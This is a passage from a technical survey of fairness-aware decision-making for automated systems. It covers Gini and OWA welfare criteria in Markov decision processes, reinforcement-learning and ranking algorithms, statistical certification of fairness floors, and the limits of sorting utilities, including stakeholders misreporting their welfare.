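Linear programming works here because the system may choose actions at random. The average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure, and it gives each stakeholder the average of their utilities under the two. Since the score is concave, a policy that no small change can improve is the best overall. Solving the program takes time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and stakeholders.

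With a single reward, some deterministic policy is always best, because the corners of the set of occupancy measures are deterministic policies and a linear function reaches its highest value at a corner. A Gini score can be highest between corners, as in the battery example, so the best policy may have to randomise, but not in every state. If we add n equations that fix the utilities at their best values, a corner solution uses at most n more state–action pairs than there are visited states. With four districts and a thousand states, some best policy therefore randomises in at most four states.

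Operators may still want a deterministic policy, for example because they have to reproduce and justify each decision. Perny and colleagues add a binary variable d(s, a) for each action in each state. At most one d in each state can be 1, and (1 − γ)·x(s, a) must be no larger than d(s, a), so the system can use only the chosen action. This makes the problem a mixed-integer program, which can take far longer to solve than a linear program.

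They report that it is NP-hard to decide whether some deterministic policy Lorenz-dominates a given utility vector, and that the same holds for Pareto dominance, so no polynomial-time algorithm is known for either problem. The earlier construction, in which the system rewards one of two stakeholders in each state, shows why. If the rewards can be any whole numbers instead of powers of two, deciding whether both stakeholders can end up with the same total means deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums, which is NP-hard. A system that tosses a fair coin for each reward gives both stakeholders the same expected total without solving that problem.

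Hardness is a worst-case property. Perny and colleagues found that the mixed-integer version remained practical for reasonably large instances in their tests on random problems.

### Covering the Lorenz-efficient policies

A committee may want to see a range of policies before it settles on weights. For a fixed number of stakeholders, Perny and colleagues can compute one of the coverings described earlier in time polynomial in the number of states and in 1/ε. Their method has three steps:

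1. Divide the possible running totals into cells, with each grid line 1 + ε times the one before.
2. For each cell, solve a linear program to find out whether any policy's running totals reach the cell's lower corner.
3. Keep one policy for each cell that has one, and skip cells that the policies already found cover.

Some grid cells are always empty because running totals of non-negative utilities never decrease. With three stakeholders, utilities up to 10,000 and ε = 10%, the grid has 186,935 cells, compared with 941,192 for a grid over the utilities themselves. On random problems with 50 states, five actions and three objectives, the direct method took 5.4 seconds at ε = 5%, while approximating the Pareto set and then filtering it took 266 seconds. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of stakeholders, as does the earlier bound on the size of coverings.

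For two stakeholders, they also give a method that finds the smallest possible cover. It repeatedly finds the furthest efficient policy that the set does not yet cover, then adds the most central policy that covers it. They tested it on more than 500 million policies, using the earlier construction in which every policy is Lorenz-efficient. Four policies covered all of them to within 5%, while the grid method kept 17.

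### Gradient methods

A linear program needs a table of every state and action, with known probabilities. Reinforcement learning needs neither. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) adapted three standard algorithms to the generalized Gini function. Two of them, A2C and PPO, adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and the Gini versions repeat four operations:

1. Run the current policy and estimate each user's expected total reward from the starting states.
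2. Sort the users by these estimates and give the largest weight to the lowest, the next largest to the second-lowest, and so on.
3. For each user, estimate which change to the network's parameters would raise that user's reward. Add up the changes using the weights.
4. Move the parameters a little in that direction.

This is ordinary reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of rewards as long as the order of users doesn't change. The third algorithm, DQN, learns to predict the future reward of each action. Its Gini version predicts a separate reward for each user and takes the action with the highest Gini score.

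Siddique and colleagues tested the algorithms on three simulations, with weights that halve from each position to the next. In one, the policy manages two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat. In another, it controls the traffic lights at a junction of four roads, and in the third it shares bandwidth among 16 computers. In all three, the Gini versions had higher Gini scores and less variation between users than the originals, but the originals did better on the plain average. At the junction, the Gini versions' average waiting time was slightly longer. DQN's Gini version did well with the two species but fell behind the others at the junction. Siddique and colleagues suggest this is because the junction calls for randomised policies, which DQN cannot learn.

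Most of these methods learn one policy for one set of weights. In their 2026 work on fair Pareto-optimal policies, Siddique and colleagues train a single network that takes the weights as an input, so a user can choose them afterwards. During training, the program draws random weights and predicts every stakeholder's future reward for each action. It takes the action with the highest Gini score under those weights and reuses the stored experience with other weights. A second version also receives the rewards so far, and a third receives them and chooses actions at random.

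In three simulations with two to seven objectives, their methods had higher Gini scores than three methods that learn many policies without a fairness criterion. On hypervolume, which also increases with variety, the third version clearly led in one simulation, with 24.4 against 17.5 for the best competing method. In the other two simulations, its lead was smaller than the variation between runs.

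Siddique and colleagues present memory and randomness as two separate ways to improve fairness, but they prove only that neither makes it worse. The 2020 proof shows that a randomised policy without memory can maximise the score of expected utilities, so memory adds nothing once the system can randomise. Memory can still help a deterministic system. If the battery serves district 1 once and district 2 from then on, the utilities are (3, 2) and the score is 2.25, compared with 1.5 for the best deterministic policy without memory and 2.4 for the coin toss. Memory also matters when the score applies to realised totals (see the previous section).

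### Frank–Wolfe for rankings

Recommender systems are a case where the model is known but the linear program is too large. Do and Usunier consider n users and m items, where each user gets a randomised ranking of the items. A user's utility is the expected value of what they see, and an item's utility is the exposure it gets. The program has on the order of n·m² variables, or more than 10^12 for 15,000 users and 15,000 items.

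They use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which moves towards one simple solution at a time. Step number T works as follows:

1. Calculate every user's utility and every item's exposure under the current policy.
2. Give each user and each item a weight according to its position, sharing weights between those that are nearly tied.
3. Sort each user's items by the resulting values, which gives one fixed ranking per user.
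4. Mix these rankings into the policy with a share of 2/(T + 2).

The result is a random mixture of fixed rankings, which the system can use directly. Sharing the weights in operation 2 matters because the score has no gradient where two utilities are equal, and the two people's weights switch abruptly when one utility passes the other. Do and Usunier smooth the score so that the weights change gradually, and they reduce the smoothing as the algorithm proceeds. Calculating the smoothed weights takes about n log n operations, the same as sorting. The algorithm converges more slowly than it would if the score were already smooth. Its error bound shrinks like 1/√T instead of 1/T, where T is the number of steps, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps instead of twice as many.

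Do and Usunier tested the method on listening data from Last.fm, with about 2,000 users and 2,500 artists, and on film ratings from MovieLens, with 15,000 users and 15,000 films. It gave better trade-offs between users' total utility and the Gini index of item exposure than the rival methods. It also did better than additive welfare functions when the aim was to help the worst-off quarter or half of users. They expected this, because their method optimises exactly the quantities that these tests measure. A more informative comparison was with an unsmoothed version of the algorithm, which stopped improving before it reached the best score on Last.fm and reached the best score more slowly on MovieLens.

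### Adjusting a system that is already trained

Retraining is expensive, and the people who want a fairer system may not control its training. The second of the 2026 methods by Siddique and colleagues leaves the trained policy unchanged. It runs the policy with a few random actions added and records how much each step raises the Gini score of the totals so far. It then trains a small separate network to predict, for each action, the sum of these increases over the rest of the run. During use, it multiplies the policy's original probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with the prediction. A single setting controls the strength of the adjustment.

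In the species simulation, the adjusted systems had the highest minimum populations, and their Gini scores often matched or exceeded those of systems trained on the Gini score. Results were less encouraging in a farming simulation with four crops. The table gives the total reward, then the reward from the worst-off crop.

| Method | PPO | A2C | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the total | 700; 0.01 | 600; 0.01 | 530; 0.09 |
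| Trained on the total, then adjusted | 804; 0.03 | 695; 0.02 | 639; 0.22 |
| Trained on the Gini score | 483; 52 | 614; 0.00 | 619; 0.05 |

The adjustment raised the total in every column but left the worst-off crop with almost nothing. One likely reason is that multiplying a tiny probability by a moderate factor leaves it tiny, so the adjusted system still rarely takes actions the original had learned to avoid. Training on the Gini score from the start helped the worst-off crop in only one of three cases.

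### Interchangeable stakeholders

Sorting is sometimes unnecessary. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) studies a central platform and the many participants it serves, such as a taxi company and its drivers. Each participant's situation evolves separately except for the platform's influence and shared limits, such as the number of passengers. The objective adds the platform's own reward to a fairness score for the participants' expected utilities.

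Their main result applies when the participants are interchangeable. They must all have the same possible states, actions, rewards and probabilities. Swapping any two must not change the probability of a starting position, and the platform must respond only to how many participants are in each state and what they do, not to which ones. Then the policy that maximizes the participants' average utility plus the platform's reward also has the highest fairness score, provided that it treats participants in the same state alike. This holds for every criterion that is symmetric, concave, never lower when someone gains, and equal to c when everyone's utility is c. These criteria include all OWAs with non-increasing weights that add up to one.

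The proof is short:

1. Take any policy and relabel the participants at random before it starts. By symmetry, the platform's expected reward stays the same, and every participant now expects the average of the original utilities.
2. Equal utilities score at least as high as the original ones, because the criterion is symmetric and concave.
3. Some policy that looks only at the current states, and treats participants in the same state alike, gives the same expected utilities as the random relabelling.
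4. The fairness score of equal utilities is their average, so maximising the average over such policies maximises the score.

The restriction to policies that treat participants alike is essential because a policy that always sends the best fares to the same ten drivers might have the same average as one that treats all drivers alike.

Interchangeability also shrinks the state space, because the system only needs to know how many participants are in each state. Suppose an electricity company maintains 100 transformers, each in one of five conditions. There are 5^100, or about 10^70, ways to assign conditions to transformers, but only about 4.6 million possible sets of counts. The system decides how many transformers in each condition to replace, within the capacity of its repair crews, and then picks that many at random from each condition.

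Even the count version is often too large to solve exactly as a linear program, so Tu and colleagues train a network on the proportion of participants in each state. They tested it on machine replacement and on taxi pricing and dispatch with New York City trip records. They report better trade-offs between fairness and efficiency than benchmark methods.

Few populations are fully interchangeable, but the same argument works within groups. If a million households fall into 50 types and households of the same type are interchangeable, at least one best policy gives all households of the same type the same expected utility. The linear program then needs only 50 utilities, with each type's shortfall multiplied by the number of households in that type. Households of the same type can still get different outcomes under this policy.

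### Where the computation goes wrong

The best policy often makes utilities equal, as it does for the two districts, and gradient methods have trouble with such ties. Near the tie, a gradient method gives district 1 the larger weight and overshoots, then gives district 2 the larger weight and overshoots again. The weights that balance the districts at the best policy are 0.4 and 0.6, and neither order of the districts produces them. A sign of this problem is that the order of stakeholders keeps changing while the score stays flat. Smoothing the weights or taking smaller steps helps, and a linear program avoids the problem.

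Very steep weights can leave the middle positions with little or no effect on the result. If all the weight is on the worst-off stakeholder, the earlier policies A and B tie although A rank-dominates B, and a solver may return either. Weights that halve at each position avoid this in theory because they are all positive. But the 21st weight is only about a millionth of the first, and solvers commonly stop at about that precision, so with 30 stakeholders the last ten positions may have no effect. Two runs with the same score but different utilities above the bottom few positions are a sign of this problem. An analyst can then solve the program again, holding the score at its best value and maximising total utility.

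Weights with few steps hurt people in the middle in another way. If everyone above the worst-off tenth has the same weight, taking 10 units from the median person and giving 10.1 to the best-off raises the score. A plot of the sorted utilities before and after shows this transfer, but the score alone does not. The analyst can add another step to the weights, or require that no running total of the sorted utilities falls below its current level.

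Increasing weights usually come from a mistake, such as sorting from best-off to worst-off. In the linear program, the multiplier at the position where the weight rises is negative. The solver can then raise the score without limit by increasing the shortfall variables, so it reports that the problem is unbounded. A learning method produces no such error, but the score is no longer concave, so different starting points can lead to different results. With weights of 1/4 for the worse-off district and 3/4 for the better-off one, a run that begins by favouring district 1 ends at (6, 0), and one that begins by favouring district 2 ends at (0, 4). Each leaves one district with nothing, and no small change raises the score of either. Siddique and colleagues' 2026 tests of unseen weights include (0.1, 0.9), which has this defect if the program uses it as position weights without sorting it first.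 Checking that the weights never increase takes one line of code and should come before any training run.

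## Checking a policy when utilities are uncertain or only some people are surveyed

The linear programs in the last section assume exact utilities, but in practice an analyst has estimates, often for only some of the people affected. A verifier has to work out what can be proved from those estimates, which depends on what the specification requires. A floor, such as "the worst-off tenth must average at least 4", concerns only the policy being checked, while an optimality requirement, such as "no available policy scores higher", also concerns every alternative. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls for a framework that certifies whether an automated system shares out scarce resources as society wants, much as control engineers already certify stability.

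### Certifying a floor

Suppose the verifier has proved a lower bound on each stakeholder's utility. Then, for every k, the sum of the k lowest bounds is a certified lower bound on Lk, the total utility of the k worst-off stakeholders under the policy. Each of these stakeholders has at least their own lower bound, so Lk is at least the sum of their bounds, which is at least the sum of the k lowest bounds. The verifier does not need to know who the worst-off people are. Similarly, the sum of the k lowest upper bounds is an upper bound on Lk.

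Policy C has estimated utilities of (4, 4, 5, 5). If each could be wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction, the running totals are at least (3.5, 7, 11.5, 16) and at most (4.5, 9, 14.5, 20). The verifier can therefore certify that the worst-off half average at least 3.5.

Errors in the utilities change an OWA by no more than the largest single error. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the truth. Adding ε to every estimate gives a list that is at least as high as the true one for everybody, and it raises the score by exactly ε because the weights add up to one. The true score is therefore at most ε above the estimated score. Subtracting ε from every estimate shows that it is at most ε below. If ε is 0.5, C's estimated Gini score of 4.25 means its true score is between 3.75 and 4.75, however many stakeholders there are.

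Other criteria lack this property. The geometric mean, which ranks policies as the Nash product does, is 0 for (0, 1) and 0.1 for (0.01, 1), so an error of 0.01 in one utility changes it by 0.1. Leximin ranks (4, 9) above (4, 5) but below (4.01, 5), so an error of 0.01 can reverse its ranking. Leximin violates continuity, which Hall and colleagues include among their axioms because it keeps a ranking robust to small errors.

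Bounding each person's utility separately can be too cautious. Suppose a storm will cut exactly one of two districts from 5 to 1. Each district's lower bound is 1, so the certified total is 2, although the true total is always 6. A verifier can avoid this by bounding a running total directly. The formula from the last section, k·t minus everyone's shortfall below t, gives a valid lower bound on Lk for any t, so the verifier needs only one well-chosen t and no sorting. With C's lower bounds and k = 3, setting t = 4.5 gives 13.5 − 2 = 11.5.

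If the verifier can simulate the world model but cannot prove bounds from it, the lower bounds have to be statistical. Cousins (2021), *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, shows that with m samples for each of g groups, and values spanning a range r, every group's sample average is within r·√(ln(2g/δ)/(2m)) of its true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. Each run of the world model yields a utility for every stakeholder, so the number of runs need not grow in proportion to the number of stakeholders. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the margin of error is 4.3% of the range for one stakeholder and 9.4% for a million.

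A margin of 9.4% is too wide to check that nobody's yearly risk of serious harm exceeds 1 in 10,000. Cousins gives a second bound that uses the variance, which is tiny for rare harms. With a million runs and a million stakeholders, its margin for risks of about 1 in 10,000 is 0.65 in 10,000.

### Certifying optimality

When the list of alternatives is short, it is easier to certify that none of them dominates a policy than that the policy dominates one of them. Suppose we want to certify that no listed alternative Lorenz-dominates C, and every utility could be wrong by up to 0.5. To rule out an alternative, the verifier needs only one position at which C's running total is higher whatever the errors are. C's lowest utility is at least 3.5, and the lowest under A, B or E is at most 2.5, so none of them can dominate C.

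D's lowest utility could also be 3.5. D would dominate C only if the estimates were a full 0.5 too high for stakeholders 1 and 2 under C, and a full 0.5 too low for stakeholders 2 and 3 under D. We could rule this out if we knew that the errors were all smaller than 0.5, or that stakeholder 2's error was the same under both policies. With errors of up to 0.5, none of the Lorenz-dominance results in the earlier table, such as C over D, is certain.

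The verifier also cannot certify that C has the highest Gini score. C's estimated score is 4.25 and D's is 3.75, but each could be off by 0.5, so D's true score could be higher. The verifier can still certify the weaker claim that the policy with the highest estimated score is within 2ε, here 1 unit, of the best on the list.

A system usually has far too many policies to list. The dual of the linear program, a companion program whose solutions limit how high the score can go, replaces the list with a certificate in two parts:

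1. Weights q1, ..., qn attached to people, which must be a mixture of the possible ways to assign the OWA's weights. As before, no policy can score above its own weighted sum Σ qi·ui. The verifier can check q with a Lorenz comparison: its running totals from the smallest weight upwards must be at least as high as those of the OWA's weights, and both lists must add up to one.
2. A number V(s) for each state s. For every action, V(s) must be at least the q-weighted reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state. Applying this inequality step after step shows that no policy can collect more than the expected V of the starting state.

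In the battery example, q consists of the weights 0.4 and 0.6 from the last section, and V is 2.4 when the battery is charged and 1.2 when it is empty. Serving district 1 gives 0.4 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 2.4, serving district 2 gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 2.4, and recharging gives 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2. No action gives more than V for its state, which confirms that the coin toss is the best policy. The Gini weights are strictly decreasing, so any policy that Lorenz-dominated the coin toss would score higher. The same three checks therefore prove that no policy Lorenz-dominates it.

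When stakeholders are interchangeable, the theorem of Tu and colleagues implies that equal weights of 1/n always work. A single upper bound on the sum of the platform's reward and the participants' average utility is then enough to certify that a policy is optimal for every OWA with non-increasing weights. The verifier still has to check that the system treats participants in the same state alike.

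### Surveying some of the stakeholders

Analysts often cannot estimate every stakeholder's utility, so they survey m stakeholders at random. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, used earlier to compare large populations, bounds the sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the sample with utility t or lower is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) of the true share, for every t at once. For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 4.3 percentage points. It does not depend on the size of the population. Reducing it to one point at the same δ requires surveying about 18,400 people.

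The inequality cannot rule out a small group at the very bottom. Even if all 1,000 people surveyed have a utility of 5, up to 4.3% of the population could still be at the lowest point of the scale. How much this matters depends on the weight a criterion gives to those people.

| Criterion | Weight on the worst-off 4.3% | Weight on the worst-off 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Gini weights | 8.4% | 0.6% |
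| Mean of the worst-off half | 8.6% | 0.6% |
| Bonferroni weights | 18% | 2.0% |
| Mean of the worst-off tenth | 43% | 3.0% |
| Mean of the worst-off hundredth | 100% | 30% |
| Minimum | 100% | 100% |

On a scale from 0 to 10, the inequality in this example gives a lower bound of 4.8 on the average utility and 2.9 on the mean utility of the worst-off tenth. It gives no useful lower bound for the worst-off hundredth or the minimum.

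These figures are too pessimistic because the inequality uses the same margin of error at every utility level. A random sample of 1,000 will almost never miss a group that makes up 4.3% of the population, and it has a 5% chance of missing one that makes up 0.3%. So if the analyst chose the threshold of 5 before the survey and nobody in the sample falls below it, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of the population does. That raises the certified mean of the worst-off tenth to 4.85 and of the worst-off hundredth to 3.5. The certified minimum is still 0, because 0.3% of a population of a million is 3,000 people who could be below the threshold.

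*A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) proves a version of the inequality whose margin of error shrinks towards the ends of the distribution. With 95% confidence, a sample of 1,000 understates the share of people below every threshold by at most about 0.7 percentage points, for thresholds that at most 1% of the population fall below.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, apply the inequality to simulated runs of a model instead of to people. They added it to a verification tool called MODES and tried it on a model with 17 billion states. From 100 runs, the tool estimated the mean of the lowest 30% of results as 8.90, with an interval from 4.56 to 10.14. From 1,000 runs, it estimated 8.71, with an interval from 7.28 to 9.21. Both intervals extend further down than up because the model could produce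 lower results than any seen in the runs. The intervals for averages, quantiles and tail means all hold simultaneously, so δ does not have to be divided among them.

A verifier could apply this method to a policy by drawing a random stakeholder with each run. If the lowest tenth of all such draws would average at least x, the policy meets a floor of x for the worst-off tenth of people, whether the analyst sorts utilities within each outcome or sorts expected utilities. The worst-off tenth of people in each outcome together make up a tenth of all person–outcome pairs, so their average cannot be below that of the lowest tenth of pairs. As shown earlier, sorting expected utilities never gives a lower score than sorting within each outcome.

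The inequality covers all thresholds at once, but only for one policy. If the analyst surveys the same 1,000 people about 1,000 candidate policies and picks the best, dividing δ among the policies raises the margin from 4.3 to 7.3 points. The panel size needed to represent a population also depends on the available options and the structure of people's preferences, as *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) argues for citizens' assemblies chosen by lottery.

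### Learning from samples

The same limits apply to choosing the best policy from a sample. The survey *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes Kitagawa and Tetenov's 2021 method for choosing the policy with the highest rank-weighted welfare in a sample. The method's worst-case loss compared with the truly best policy shrinks in proportion to √(v/m), where v measures how varied the candidate policies are and m is the sample size. This rate is the same as for the plain average, and no method can achieve a uniformly faster one.

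The rate leaves out a constant that can be large. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) bounds the loss for several criteria by multiplying the bound for the average by a constant specific to each criterion. For an OWA, an error in population shares changes the score by at most the product of that error, the range of utilities and the largest weight relative to an equal share. The last factor is 1 for the average, about 2 for the Gini weights and 10 for the mean of the worst-off tenth. For the Bonferroni weights it grows without limit as the population grows. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) maximises the mean of the worst-off share directly, but according to the survey its bounds are asymptotic, so they give no guarantee for a sample of a given size.

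Cousins's fair-PAC learning, named after the standard "probably approximately correct" model, requires a sample size that works for any population and any "malfare" function. A malfare function measures overall harm by taking a power mean of the groups' losses, with a power of at least 1. Cousins shows that, for many ways of measuring loss, any class of models that is learnable in the standard sense is also fair-PAC learnable. No single sample size works for all welfare functions, because some, such as the geometric mean, are unstable. In *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, Cousins (2023) finds that welfare functions are exponentially harder to optimise than malfare functions when the power is near 0, as for the geometric mean, or when the smallest group's weight is near 0. Otherwise, they are only polynomially harder.

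Whom to survey depends on the criterion used to rank policies. *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem* (Cousins, 2022) shows that average welfare is sensitive to the average error across groups, while minimum welfare is sensitive to errors for disadvantaged groups. There is often little data on minorities, so a learned model can look fair in training and still produce bad outcomes for them.

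Suppose 5% of people belong to a disadvantaged minority, and an analyst surveys 1,000 people at random, of whom 50 are from the minority. By Cousins's formula, the margin of error for the minority's average utility is 21% of the utility range. Surveying 500 people from each group cuts this to 6.6%, but raises the margin for the population average from 5.6% to 6.6%. The second survey is much better for checking a floor on the worse-off group's average utility.

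An analyst might also try to learn the criterion. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, infer a decision maker's welfare function from pairs of utility vectors and the choice made between them. They assume that the function is a power mean and that the utilities are known. If everyone has equal weight, as anonymity requires, the number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of people, but if the weights are unknown, it grows slightly faster than the number of people. If a random 25% of the choices are mistaken, four times as many comparisons are needed, and if 40% are, twenty-five times as many.

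### When the model or the sample is wrong

The two facts about sorted bounds and OWA errors are arithmetic, so they hold whenever the bounds on individual utilities are correct. If the world model leaves out a harm, or the utilities are not on one scale, the certified floor may be wrong. Running more simulations does not fix this, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

A certificate of optimality is more fragile than a floor because it relies on the model being right about actions the system never takes, while a floor relies only on what happens under the chosen policy. In the battery example, suppose the remote district actually gets a reward of 4 each time, not 3. The coin toss then gives utilities of (2.4, 3.2), so a floor of 2.4 for each district still holds. But the certificate of optimality is false, because serving district 1 more often would raise the score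 from 2.6 to 2.82. If the reward is actually 2, district 2 gets only 1.6 and the floor fails too.

The survey bounds fail if some people could never have been in the sample. Suppose the survey is by phone and 5% of the population have no phone. The verifier must then allow for the possibility that all of them are at the bottom, along with 4.3% of everyone else, or about 9.1% of the population. In the example where everyone surveyed has a utility of 5, the certified mean for the worst-off tenth falls from 2.9 to 0.5. Surveying more people shrinks the 4.3% but not the 5%. People without phones may well be among the worst-off, so the actual error could be close to this worst case.

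Measurements taken while the system runs can expose some of these errors. Hall and colleagues point out that feedback lets a controller compensate for outside influences and makes it possible to define fairness by outcomes instead of decisions. Each month, an operator can compare the measured utilities of the worst-off tenth with the floor and intervene if they fall short, provided the measurements include those people. These checks cannot confirm that the policy is optimal, because nobody observes the utilities that other policies would have produced.

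## What sorting discards, and when that is acceptable

A verifier can certify that the worst-off tenth of people have an average utility of at least 4 without finding out who they are. This makes the proof easier, but the criterion then leaves out everything the analyst could have learned from people's identities. Every sorted criterion gives the same result for all 24 permutations of four utilities. Fairness requires this in some settings, but in others it hides what people object to most.

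### What a sorted vector leaves out

Suppose operators run the grid under policy B today, and an analyst recommends A because it rank-dominates B. Switching to A changes everyone's utility. Stakeholder 1 goes from 3 to 9 and stakeholder 3 from 2 to 6, while stakeholder 2 drops from 8 to 2 and stakeholder 4 from 5 to 3. But the sorted utilities go from (2, 3, 5, 8) to (2, 3, 6, 9), just as they would if the two best-off stakeholders each gained 1 and the other two kept what they had.

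The two losses add up to 8, and no other assignment of A's four utilities causes a larger total loss. The assignment (3, 9, 2, 6) Pareto-dominates B, so nobody would lose anything under it. Yet every sorted criterion ranks this assignment and A equally.

Sorting each decision separately can also hide a person who loses every time. Hall and colleagues consider a controller that twice assigns a task to one or both of two people. Whoever gets the whole task bears a cost of 10, and if they split it, each bears a cost of 8. A policy's score is the highest cost that anyone bears, so lower is better. The last row of the table adds a policy that gives person 1 both tasks.

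| Policy | Highest cost in each task, added up | Highest total cost after both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Split both tasks | 16 | 16 |
| Person 1, then person 2 | 20 | 10 |
| A coin toss for each task | 20 | 15 on average |
| Person 1 both times | 20 | 20 |

If the analyst scores the tasks one at a time, taking turns looks no better than giving person 1 both tasks. The difference appears only if the analyst adds up each person's costs before finding the highest total.

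Sorting utilities separately for each AI system discards whether the same people are worst off in all of them. Suppose ten systems serve the same million people, and each one reports the average utility of its worst-off tenth. If membership in the ten bottom groups is independent, a given person has a 1 in 10 billion chance of being in all of them. If the groups are identical, the same 100,000 people are in all ten. The ten reported averages could be the same in both cases. Hall and colleagues ask whether judgements about inequality should extend across domains, but leave the question open.

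Utilities also don't show how people came to have them. Suppose two people invest 75 and 25 in a venture that earns 100, and utility is proportional to money. A split of (50, 50) Lorenz-dominates (75, 25), though many people would call the second split fair because both investors get the same return. Or suppose one household pays a lower tariff because it has agreed to power cuts, and its neighbour pays the full price. Cutting off the first gives utilities of (4, 9) and cutting off the second gives (9, 4), which are the same after sorting. These outcomes would also be the same after sorting if one household had caused the shortage by overloading the line.

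A sorted vector also doesn't show whether losses fall on one social group. If a minority makes up 10% of a million people, about 100 of the worst-off 1,000 would belong to it by chance, but all 1,000 could belong to it without changing the sorted vector. An analyst can detect this by sorting group averages, but that hides differences within each group, as the transport example showed.

Finally, sorting discards exposure, meaning how much a person's utility depends on the system. The sorted vector (1, 8) could describe someone whose illness leaves them at 1 under every policy and a healthy neighbour at 8. It could also describe a case where the system lowered one person's utility from 9 to 1.

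The unsorted utility vector doesn't record contracts, investments, group membership or exposure either, but as long as it lists people by name, an analyst can look these things up. Sorting removes the link between each utility and the person it belongs to.

### Gaining by understating one's welfare

Anyone who can influence their own entry in the vector has a reason to look worse off than they are. Suppose four stakeholders report their own utilities. Under the Gini weights, (7, 5, 3, 1)/16, policy C wins when everyone is truthful. Now suppose stakeholder 1 subtracts 3 from their reported utility for every policy.

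| Policy | Score with true reports | Score after the understatement | Stakeholder 1's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 3.31 | 9 |
| B | 3.25 | 2.06 | 3 |
| C | 4.25 | 2.94 | 4 |
| D | 3.75 | 3.19 | 6 |
| E | 3.25 | 1.94 | 1 |

A now wins, which raises stakeholder 1's true utility from 4 to 9 and lowers stakeholder 2's from 4 to 2. The lie would not change the ranking under the plain sum, because it lowers every policy's total by 3. Under the Gini weights, it lowers A's score by only 3/16, since stakeholder 1 is at the top of A's list even after subtracting 3, but it lowers C's score by 21/16, since stakeholder 1 is at the bottom of C's list.

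Others can do the same. If stakeholder 1 claims a utility of 0 under everything except A, and stakeholder 2 claims 0 under everything except E, then E wins and stakeholder 1 ends up with 1. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite this kind of incentive as one reason not to make aggregate preferences the target of AI alignment.

One defence against misreporting is to replace reports with measurements. Hall and colleagues note that people cannot misreport a quantity the operator measures, such as the electricity a household feeds into the grid. But the measurement has to rank policies as the true utilities would. For criteria that use both levels and differences, Hall and colleagues show that this generally requires the measurement to equal α + β·u, where u is a person's true utility and α and β are the same for everybody. Hours without power would fail this test if some households have batteries, because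 an hour without power harms them less.

Sorting can also be defended when people report limits instead of utilities. Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, studies how to combine individual judgements about the range of acceptable behaviour, such as the lowest and highest reasonable driving speeds. His "endpoint rules" sort everyone's lower limits and pick the one at a fixed position, then do the same with the upper limits. He proves that these are the only rules that treat people alike, never reward a false report, and move the result by the same amount if everyone's range moves by that amount. The condition on false reports assumes that people prefer a result closer to their own range.

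Averaging treats people alike, but it lets them gain influence by exaggerating. Suppose three people would accept yearly risks of at most 1, 2 and 6 in a million. The median is 2 and the average is 3. If the third person claims to accept 100 in a million, the median is still 2, but the average rises to about 34. A specification writer could therefore take the median of people's risk limits and check the measured risk against it. This doesn't rank the policies that stay within the limit.

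### Who is on the list

Before sorting, the analyst must decide whose utilities to include, and that choice can reverse even the strongest rankings. When all four stakeholders are included, A rank-dominates B. If the analyst leaves out stakeholder 3, the sorted utilities are (2, 3, 9) under A and (3, 5, 8) under B. The running totals are then (2, 5, 14) and (3, 8, 16), so B Lorenz-dominates A.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) define stakeholders in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* as the people whom an AI system will affect, and whose preferences its designers should therefore ideally consider. They add that others may have to represent small children and animals, whose preferences are hard to obtain. But developers have often recruited evaluators through platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, whose workers can differ greatly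 from the people the system affects.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* also counts everyone affected, often the public at large. It leaves out the company that controls the system because that company ultimately decides what the system does. The paper warns that a formal framework cannot identify marginalised stakeholders without institutional work, and that global supply chains make it harder to find everyone affected.

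Even where the law refers to a community, who counts as a member varies. Miller gives the example of defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, a claimant may rely on the view of "a substantial and respectable minority", while in the United Kingdom the general community's view decides. The same words can therefore be defamatory in one country and not in the other, even if people in both hold the same range of opinions. Similarly, two analysts who agree on every utility can disagree about policies because they count different people.

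### Reasons to treat everyone alike

Hall and colleagues call anonymity natural wherever everyone has equal standing. Miller finds that the law generally treats the views of community members equally, and that people usually presume legislators, judges on a court and independent states to be equals. An AI system that serves the public often has no obvious reason to depart from equal treatment. If two households have the same needs and pay the same tariff, a grid operator would struggle to justify giving more weight to an hour of electricity for one than for the other.

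In the best-known philosophical argument for sorting, people choose rules without knowing who they will be. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls placed them behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing their own class, wealth or talents, and concluded that they would give priority to the worst-off position. John Harsanyi instead supposed that each person had an equal chance of being anyone, which leads them to choose the highest average utility. The two disagree about how much weight each position deserves, but in both versions nobody has a reason to prefer A to one of its permutations, because nobody knows which utility would be theirs.

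Behind the veil, everyone would choose A over B. Stakeholder 2, who would lose 6 units if A were chosen, can object that the veil hides the facts in dispute. Someone with a contract for uninterrupted supply has no reason to ignore it unless contracts are irrelevant, which the argument was supposed to show rather than assume.

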